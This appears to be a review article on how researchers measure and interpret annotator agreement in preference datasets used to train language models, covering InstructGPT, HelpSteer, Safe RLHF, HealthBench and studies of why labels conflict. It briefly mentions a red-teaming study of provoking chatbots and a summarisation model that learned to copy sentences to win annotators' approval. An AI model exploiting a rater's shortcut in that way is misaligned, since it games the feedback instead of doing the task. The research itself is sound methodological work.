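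Most of the errors Klie and colleagues found were in how papers interpreted agreement values. In 52% of cases, the paper stated a value without interpreting it. In another 27%, it used its own description, such as "reasonable" for values below 0.3. Only 16% cited a published scale, and 5% compared the value with earlier work. Papers that used a scale often misapplied it. Klie and colleagues say the Landis and Koch scale was designed for two labels, but papers used it for tasks with more, and some used the ranges for Cohen's kappa to judge Fleiss' kappa.

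Papers also made mistakes in how they calculated or reported agreement. Several used Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, for items labelled by more than two, without making clear how they had combined the scores for each pair. Seven used correlation as a measure of agreement. Ten did not identify their measure clearly, for example by writing only "κ", which could mean Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa.

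The samples were also small. Of the 91 agreement values that came from only part of a dataset, 47 were calculated from 200 items or fewer, and 26 from 100 or fewer. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement values. Most of the reported alpha values were below 0.667, the level under which Krippendorff considers labels unreliable, though people may reasonably disagree on some of the tasks.

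The field as a whole probably does worse than these findings suggest, because the review covered well-known datasets from leading conferences and journals. The review is also limited because one author labelled all the papers. That author went over them several times to correct mistakes, but without a second annotator the review could not measure agreement on its own labels.

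## Agreement rates reported by the makers of preference data

Developers of language models have published agreement rates for their own annotators since at least 2019. When the task is to choose the better of two responses, most of these rates fall between 60% and 80%, compared with 50% for random choices. Some rates measure agreement between two annotators, some between an annotator and a supervising researcher, and a few between two researchers. Agreement between researchers is a useful reference point because it shows how often the people who designed the task agree with each other.

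### Closer supervision at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, choose the best of four texts. One task was to continue a book passage in a happy tone, and another was to summarise a Reddit post. Five annotators answered each question in a small sample, and two of the paper's authors later answered 100 of those questions for each task.

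With four options, random choices would match 25% of the time. Two authors agreed on 62% of the happy continuations and 61% of the summaries. An author and an annotator agreed on only 44% and 38%, and two annotators on 38% and 46%. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between authors and annotators, but the table in its appendix, which separates every pairing, assigns them to pairs of annotators.)

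The annotators seem to have judged summaries by a different standard than the authors did. The model trained on their choices copied whole sentences from the Reddit post 71% of the time, and annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which the instructions did not discourage. The agreement rates fit this explanation, since annotators agreed with each other on summaries more often than with the authors. But the difference is only eight points, and the rate of agreement with the authors has a margin of five. Scale's quality checks might also have missed the problem. They mostly tested freelancers on items where a small group of trusted annotators agreed, so the checks would not have caught a misreading that group shared.

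Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this. They sent out comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control than collecting labels continuously while the model trained. They also worked much more closely with the annotators. Before writing the instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few annotators. New annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered annotators' questions in a chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers.

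Annotators then agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The researchers' rate has a standard error of four points, so the difference could be due to chance. The 77% comes only from comparisons between summaries by one model. Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers on an estimated 73% of comparisons and with each other on 72%. Rates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators and hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient and easiest. Researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them with each other.

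After correction for chance, as in kappa, agreement between researchers about Reddit summaries hardly changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020, while agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. This suggests that the annotators had moved closer to the researchers and that the task had not simply become easier. However, choosing the best of four summaries is a somewhat different task from choosing the better of two, and Stiennon and colleagues changed several things at once, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training, conversation or dismissals.

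### Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI tested candidate annotators on how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a cutoff of about 75% for each. It also graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The final team had about 40 contractors.

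The builders had practical reasons for selecting annotators this way. Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They defined the task as producing summaries that were good by the researchers' own judgement, so an annotator who disagreed with the researchers was doing it less well. InstructGPT's prompts were more varied and sometimes controversial, and OpenAI wanted people who would notice potentially harmful responses. A small team was also easier to stay in touch with.

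Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers raises agreement even if no annotator gets better at the task. Suppose 60% of candidates take "helpful" to mean "safe", 40% take it to mean "detailed", and the two readings lead to different choices in 40% of pairs. Every candidate applies their own reading correctly 90% of the time. The researchers mean "safe" and make no mistakes. Candidates who share their reading match them on 90% of pairs and the others on 58%, so a long test with a 75% cutoff would remove nearly everyone who reads "helpful" as "detailed".

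| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators and researchers | 77% | 90% |
| Agreement between annotators | 70% | 82% |
| Annotators who take "helpful" to mean "detailed" | 40% | 0% |

A low score doesn't show why a candidate disagreed with the researchers. Someone who interprets the task as the researchers do but makes mistakes on 42% of pairs would also score 58%, and dropping that person would improve the data. On a test of 50 pairs, about a fifth of candidates whose long-run agreement is 70% would reach 75% by luck. Because the scores of candidates who pass partly reflect good luck, a project should measure their agreement again on new items.

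Screened annotators do not always agree with each other more often than unscreened ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 72.6% agreement among the screened contractors who labelled the training data, and 77.3% among a separate group whom OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without screening. The two groups may have labelled different items, so the difference doesn't show that screening reduced agreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding annotators with lower agreement did not make their reward model more accurate, although all the annotators in that comparison had already passed the initial test.

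The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they had trained the model towards the preferences of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and towards their own, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. To save money, they usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so most of the training data does not record where contractors would have disagreed.

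A screening test can avoid some of this narrowing if it uses pairs with an obvious answer. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, prospective annotators had to get at least nine out of ten easy pairs right. That should exclude careless people without favouring one taste over another. Four annotators then labelled each pair in the main task. When the researchers compared each annotator with the other three, agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of instruction.

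Anthropic did not select for agreement in its first large preference dataset. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to talk to a chatbot and choose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one if they were trying to provoke it. Annotators largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers judged annotators by how well they wrote, which was easy to check, expecting that good writers would also choose well. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

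Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the annotators' on about 320 items and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. Close calls probably don't explain the low rate, because the dataset already excluded ties and the weakest preferences, but the researchers suspected that these items were unrepresentative. The difference between this rate and the 77% for summaries doesn't measure the effect of selection, because judging an open-ended conversation is a different task from judging a summary.

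### Approval by researchers

In two later safety projects, researchers agreed with about 90% of the annotators' labels. *BeaverTails* (2023) is a dataset of questions and answers that annotators marked as harmful or harmless. The research team checked their work and required at least 90% agreement. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Early disputes included whether a harmless answer also had to be correct. The team did not require 100% because it considered this unrealistic and commercially unviable for the labelling company.

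*Safe RLHF* (2023) presents a way of training chatbots on separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons. Researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of what they inspected. When annotators gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed on 61.65% of comparisons, and the approval rate fell below 80%.

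The 90% approval rate is too high to be ordinary agreement on the same items. If two annotators each match a researcher on 90% of comparisons, they can differ from each other on at most 10% + 10% = 20%, so they must agree on at least 80%. These annotators agreed less than 70% of the time. Perhaps the inspected items were easier than the rest, or annotators had already corrected them. Or the researchers may have approved labels that they found defensible but would not have chosen themselves. This is sensible for close calls, but it can make an approval rate much higher than the agreement between people who label independently.

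The next table lists the different pairings separately. All figures are raw percentages, and a dash means the project did not report that detail alongside its rates.

| Project and task | Two annotators | Annotator and researcher | Two researchers | Items and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: happiest of four continuations | 38% | 44% | 62% | 100 items, no tie option |
| Ziegler and colleagues: best of four summaries | 46% | 38% | 61% | 100 items, no tie option |
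| Stiennon and colleagues: better of two summaries by one model | — | 77% | 73% | Without "indifferent" answers |
| Stiennon and colleagues: better of two summaries, training set | 72% | 73% | — | Without "indifferent" answers |
| InstructGPT: better response to varied prompts | 72.6% screened, 77.3% unscreened | — | — | — |
| Bai and colleagues: better of two chatbot replies | — | About 63% | — | About 320 items, without ties or the weakest preferences |
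| *BeaverTails*: harmful or harmless | — | 88–92% after two months | — | Inspected batches, no tie option |
| *Safe RLHF*: separate preferences | 69.00% helpfulness, 66.53% safety | At least 90% approval | — | Approval from a 10% inspection |
| *Safe RLHF*: one overall preference | 61.65% | Below 80% approval | — | Approval from a 10% inspection |
| *HREF*: better of two responses | 67.0%, each against the other three | — | — | Four annotators per pair |

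### Scales and filters

Other projects have published chance-corrected figures, which depend heavily on how the researchers treat the scale. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots into harmful behaviour. Each attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. For 1,000 attacks, three other people read the conversation and rated it on the same scale. The paper calls them reviewers, but they could not change the attacker's rating.

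Fleiss' kappa, which ignores the order of the scale, was 0.32 for the four ratings. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings. The attackers may have judged differently because they knew what they had been trying to achieve or wanted to have succeeded.

NVIDIA's preference datasets have much higher figures, partly because the company processes the labels before measuring agreement. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa weighted by the squared distance between ratings, was initially 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after the labelling company put every annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews. The reviewers were checking existing annotations, so the increase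 does not measure independent agreement.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Annotators could also mark that neither response was valid, and the researchers discarded any item with even one such label. For each remaining item, they kept the three labels that agreed most, and discarded the item if those three were more than two points apart. Weighted kappa for the 40,476 items left after this filtering was 0.890. It was nearly the same for general, scientific and coding questions, and slightly lower, at 0.857, for items in languages other than English.

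Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. Two of the five prefer the second response, but the filter keeps only −2, −1 and −1, so the item enters the dataset with three people in favour of the first. The effect would be even stronger with a two-way choice, because at least three of any five labels must match. Keeping the three that agree most would then produce perfect agreement even if all five annotators had chosen at random. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering contributed to the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The 0.890 measures agreement among the released labels, and the annotators must have agreed less than that before filtering.

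### Expert graders

Experts have increasingly taken over the grading of difficult work, and their agreement on two-way choices is no higher than that of ordinary annotators. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by human experts, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's score $H$ was 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement between two graders was

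$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Two graders scored 0 for agreement if they preferred different pieces of work, and received half credit if one had a preference and the other called a tie. Average agreement was 70.8% on 208 of the 220 public tasks. The researchers left out the other 12 because an automated grader they were also testing could not handle them reliably. They considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the researchers' scores have an order, although weighted kappa and ordinal versions of alpha are designed for ordered data.

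Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work was easier to tell apart from a human's and that graders seldom preferred it. Chance also contributes. If there were no ties and two graders each rejected a random 80% of a model's work, they would agree on 68% of comparisons, compared with 50% if each rejected a random half.

Physicians also disagree when they decide whether a chatbot's replies meet specific criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) re-analysed 29,511 of these decisions by 186 physicians, with two physicians for most decisions. They disagreed on 22.5%. The rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about how a reply expresses uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context from the user.

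Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is only about 0.36, compared with about 0.45 for InstructGPT's screened contractors if the contractors' two options were equally common. The physicians' raw agreement was higher, at 77.5% compared with 72.6%, but they judged that replies met the criteria 77% of the time, so they would agree $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 64.6\%$ of the time by chance.

HealthBench compares graders using macro-F1, as does *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. Macro-F1 is the average of a grader's F1 scores for "met" and "not met", with one physician's decisions taken as correct. Graders who always choose the more common answer score low on it. Someone who marked every criterion as met would agree with a typical HealthBench physician 77% of the time, but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

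Measured agreement is also higher when annotators are compared with a group instead of another individual. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded the same 159 answers. The researchers compared each physician with the shared judgement of the other two, or with a fourth physician's decision when those two disagreed. If every physician were right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, any two would agree on 68% of two-way decisions, but each would match this kind of reference on 74%, because the group makes fewer mistakes than one person does. Similarly, in Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for single annotators to 77% for the majority of three.

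The figures in this table all compare people of equal standing.

| Project | Statistic | Result | Items | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues: attacker and three others | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 on five points, 0.49 on two | 1,000 attacks | No tie option |
| Ganguli and colleagues: the three others only | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 on two points | 1,000 attacks | No tie option |
| *HelpSteer2*: helpfulness ratings | Weighted kappa | 0.465 before review, 0.706 after | 21,362 responses in the final dataset | Not applicable |
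| Wang and colleagues: preferences after filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.890 | 40,476 pairs | No tie option, but averages of zero count |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: expert comparisons | $1 - \lvert H_1 - H_2 \rvert$ | 70.8% | 208 tasks | Half credit against a preference |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*: criteria met or not | Raw agreement | 77.5% | 29,511 decisions | No tie option |

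### Reading causes into the figures

Annotators can reach high agreement by following rules that measure the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded. But the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, and few viewers would accept that grouping. A chatbot project that trains and selects annotators until they match its researchers runs a similar risk if the chatbot's users want something different from what the researchers want.

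Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same rate. InstructGPT's screened contractors disagreed on 27.4% of comparisons, which could happen in at least three ways. They might all have wanted the same thing but each independently chosen the wrong response 16.4% of the time, since $2 \times 0.164 \times 0.836 = 0.274$. They might have made no mistakes, but 16.4% of them always wanted the opposite of what the others wanted. Or they might have been unanimous on 45% of pairs and seen so little difference between the responses in the rest that they chose at random. Extra labels would help correct the mistakes in the first case, but in the second they would only make the majority more likely to outvote the minority.

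Researchers sometimes assume one of these explanations without testing it. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, describe 20–40% of the preferences used in training as "noisy", meaning that they differ from a true preference such as an expert's. They chose how much noise to simulate partly from published disagreement rates, including 19–37% for human annotators. Those rates are error rates only if the expert is always right and there is one correct preference for everyone. Even then, the disagreement rate between two annotators of equal standing would not be their error rate, because either of them could have made the mistake. In the InstructGPT example, a disagreement rate of 27.4% corresponds to an error rate of 16.4% for each person.

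## What re-examination of labelled data shows about causes

A disagreement rate can have several explanations, so some researchers have re-examined finished datasets to find out why the labels conflict. They have found plausible causes for most of the disagreements they read, but it is harder to tell how often each was the actual cause.

### Ten causes of conflicting preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotators' labels for two preference datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. They could call a tie, or mark their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply separately on a five-point scale, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's scores for the two replies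 in a pair as that annotator's preference. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out, for a total of about 12,000 pairs.

The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of those preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. They then read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair could have more than one cause.

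| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one chatbot describes itself as a server and the other shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | Replies of 356 and 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Two regional hot pots compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
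| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | More and less technical explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one chatbot objects and the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one chatbot gives up and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
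| Refusals | Complying or refusing | One chatbot helps to design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two replies object in different ways to a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a reply | A reply to a question about number theory recommends a method for finding primes, which does not solve the problem | 14% | 24% |

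The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset, so a typical contested pair had one or two causes. The shares are rough because, with 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. They also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies, which probably explains why it has so many more disputes over refusals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than from annotators' mistakes, but their evidence for discounting mistakes is thin. Their "errors" class covers mistakes in the replies, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. No class covers an annotator who skimmed the replies or clicked the wrong button. If a careless annotator chose the longer necklace reply and everyone else chose the shorter one, a researcher who read the pair later would see 356 words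 against 53 and record verbosity as the cause.

The researchers also classified only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Chatbot replies often differ in length even when all annotators prefer the same one, so length explains disagreement only if replies differ in length more, or differently, in contested pairs than in unanimous ones.

Even when the cause of a disagreement is correctly identified, the remedy may not be obvious. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, a dispute about length may come from subjectivity or ambiguity. A guideline stating that the replies are for people reading on a phone would settle many of the ambiguous cases, but it is impossible to tell from the dataset which cases are ambiguous.

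### Reward models and judges on contested pairs

A reward model should give two replies similar scores when people disagree about which is better. To see whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using majority labels for some and every individual label for others. They then tested each model on 500 new pairs of replies.

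Training on every label made the models less confident. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the average predicted probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring reply fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the gap between the two replies' scores was still about as large for contested pairs as for agreed ones, so it could not show which pairs were contested.

Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of opinion about each reply. It gives reply A a mean score $\mu_A$ and a spread $\sigma_A$, and the difference between two replies then follows a normal distribution:

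$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between annotators' opinions of the two replies, which the researchers estimated during training from the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of annotators giving each answer matches the actual share.

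Suppose reply A's mean score is 0.5 higher than reply B's. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly everyone either slightly prefers A or calls it a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, about 31% significantly prefer A and 16% significantly prefer B. A model with only one score per reply could give the same gap in both cases.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts how many annotators would give each of the five scores to a reply. It treats a reply as divisive if both the lowest and the highest score are likely. The table compares how well the models predict annotators' choices and detect contested pairs. The detection score is the probability that a model rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

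| Reward model | MultiPref: choices | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: choices | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| One score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | — | — | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Predicting the spread does not reduce accuracy, and it improves detection from slightly worse than guessing to somewhat better. With a score of 0.615, the model still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order almost 40% of the time. A developer could use it to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too inaccurate to replace annotators.

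Language models used as judges have a similar problem, in that they often pick a winner even when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave one a standard judging prompt, and it picked a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref's high-agreement pairs and 73.8% of its contested ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Picking a winner is reasonable if most people prefer one reply, but the judge also favoured certain kinds of reply. When annotators were split between a reply that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

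This affects developers who have a fixed policy for disputed requests, such as refusing whenever some users would want a refusal. Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a model judge. People could reasonably differ on whether to comply with 21 of them, and the judge favoured compliance every time. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that response lost five times. The researchers recommend leaving contested prompts out of general benchmarks. This would make the scores fairer, but the benchmarks would no longer cover borderline requests, where developers' policies differ most.

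### Similar prompts, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets with 100-point scales to measure how often annotators contradict themselves. One was PRISM, in which people talked to chatbots and rated the replies. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how similar prompts were in meaning by comparing numerical representations of them from a language model. They paired prompts rated by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

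Many of these differences look justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt and the same reply. Another 70 had the same prompt but different replies, and the ratings were meant to measure the replies. An appendix to the paper counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same threshold and gives a rate of 54.9%. The most likely reason for such a different total is that the appendix matched prompts alone, which would bring in many more comparisons between different replies.

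All 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues created their prompts by asking a language model for 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, so two similar prompts could easily deserve different ratings. A member of Ghafouri's team judged that only three of the seven pairs were equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The average ratings were 28 and 51, so a rater who gave exactly those scores would count as inconsistent.

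On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. That is about 80 of the 240 inconsistencies, so roughly two-thirds came from prompts that even the researcher did not consider equivalent. The three pairs may not all be equivalent either. Two of the prompts asked, in different technical language, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording, but the average ratings for the two prompts were also 15 points apart, so many people may have seen a real difference in danger.

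But some of the inconsistency is real. One PRISM annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were the same. They decided that 25 showed no real preference, because nobody could plausibly hold a strong view about a greeting. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. One such person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. They inferred these causes from the subject matter, and other explanations are possible. For example, the person who rated the greetings may have been comparing each one with the other replies in that conversation.

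### Removing inconsistent annotators

In the abstract of the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the underlying simulation, they drew five annotators at a time and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may come from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

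The test of consistency here was also different from the paired prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings}}$$

A low ratio means that an annotator rated the prompts in a theme similarly, which is good only if the prompts deserve similar ratings. Suppose a theme includes one question about the safe dose of a medicine and one about the lethal dose. An annotator who rates both 80 will tend to look more consistent than one who rates them 10 and 95, although the second annotator has read them more carefully.

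The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Removing the other half may therefore remove noise, people with a more permissive view, or people who distinguish between requests on the same subject. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Until someone tests that, the changed labels show that the choice of annotators matters, but not which group's labels are better.

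### More than one acceptable answer

Annotators who must choose between two replies can disagree even if they all find both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a reason.

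For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most popular reply discards answers that are valid from another cultural or practical point of view. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia in its wider form, with Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963.

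The 79% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Participants marked 625 of the 963 replies they saw as acceptable, or 65%. If each judgement had been a coin weighted to land on "acceptable" 65% of the time, a given reply would win a majority with probability

$$3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$$

and at least two of the three replies would do so for about 80% of prompts. So people who ignored the content entirely could have produced the same result. The written reasons are better evidence. On whether staff at a private company should use Malay, for example, all three participants accepted practical advice, and two of them also accepted a reply about the tension between national identity and business custom.

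Chua and colleagues also report that all three reply positions had majority support about equally often, but one looked dominant when they kept a single winner per prompt, with 57 wins against 36 and 14. The method of breaking ties could account for much of that lead, because 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner.

The study measured how often people accept several replies, but it did not observe which replies are valid. It proposes that training should preserve every valid answer, but offers no tested method for doing so. Ordinary preference training may also lose less information than the argument suggests, because a reward model can give high scores to two replies at once. The loss is clearest when a project records a single winner and discards the information that the other reply was also acceptable.

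### Changes during the work

An annotator's standards may also shift over a day or a month. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, changes which replies annotators prefer, and suspect that strained annotators favour replies offering immediate and unconditional emotional support.

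Their argument is that such a shift would not average out. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more supportive reply by $\delta$, then the overall probability moves from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47, however many annotators there are. A reward model that fits this split exactly gives the supportive reply an advantage of $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. Training the chatbot can then enlarge the effect. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the supportive reply by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is 3.3 if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

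All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured nothing on preference annotators, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material all day. They also outline a pilot study that would look for the predicted emotional style in three versions of an open model, but they say it could not show that the annotators' state had caused that style.

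Two other projects did measure changes within annotators, though on different tasks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people through successive batches of sentiment labels. At the start, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average, and by the sixth and seventh batches this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. The increase was steady for two of the three. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell fastest, which fits the paper's explanation that tired annotators were labelling without much thought. But a change in the texts could have a similar effect. If three labels are equally common and in random order, runs average 1.5. If one label's share is 60% and the others' are 20% each, runs average about 1.8.

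*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two annotators mark which instances they found annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice, and they gave the same label both times to 61 and 67 of them. One annotator's standard hardly changed. The other marked 5.6% of one group of items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch. The items were in random order, so the change probably came from the annotator, but the labels are not enough to tell whether the cause was mood, practice or something else.

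### Habits that identify an annotator

Other differences between annotators are stable enough for a model to learn. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets in which annotators wrote questions or sentences and also supplied the answers. A few annotators wrote most of the examples.

A language model learned to recognise the five annotators who had written the most examples from their text alone. Its F1 scores for them were between 0.76 and 0.91 in CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its score was 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of the examples. It did much worse, with every score below 0.5, on MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 people.

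Geva and colleagues then tested whether models could answer questions by people whose work was missing from the training data. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions from groups of new authors than on a random sample of the same size. The new authors' questions might have been harder, so the researchers ran another test on the most productive authors, moving a small part of one person's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed in MNLI. The gains suggest that the model had lacked information about the author's habits.

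These results do not carry over directly to preference labels, because a person who writes a question leaves many more clues than one who picks A or B. But annotators' choices also show habits. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examined annotators who decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one dataset, all four annotators favoured "neither", to different degrees, and in another, three leaned slightly towards "follows". They also differed in the kinds of reasons they gave. When a small team labels most of a preference dataset, as about 40 contractors did for InstructGPT, habits like these could be a noticeable part of what the reward model learns.

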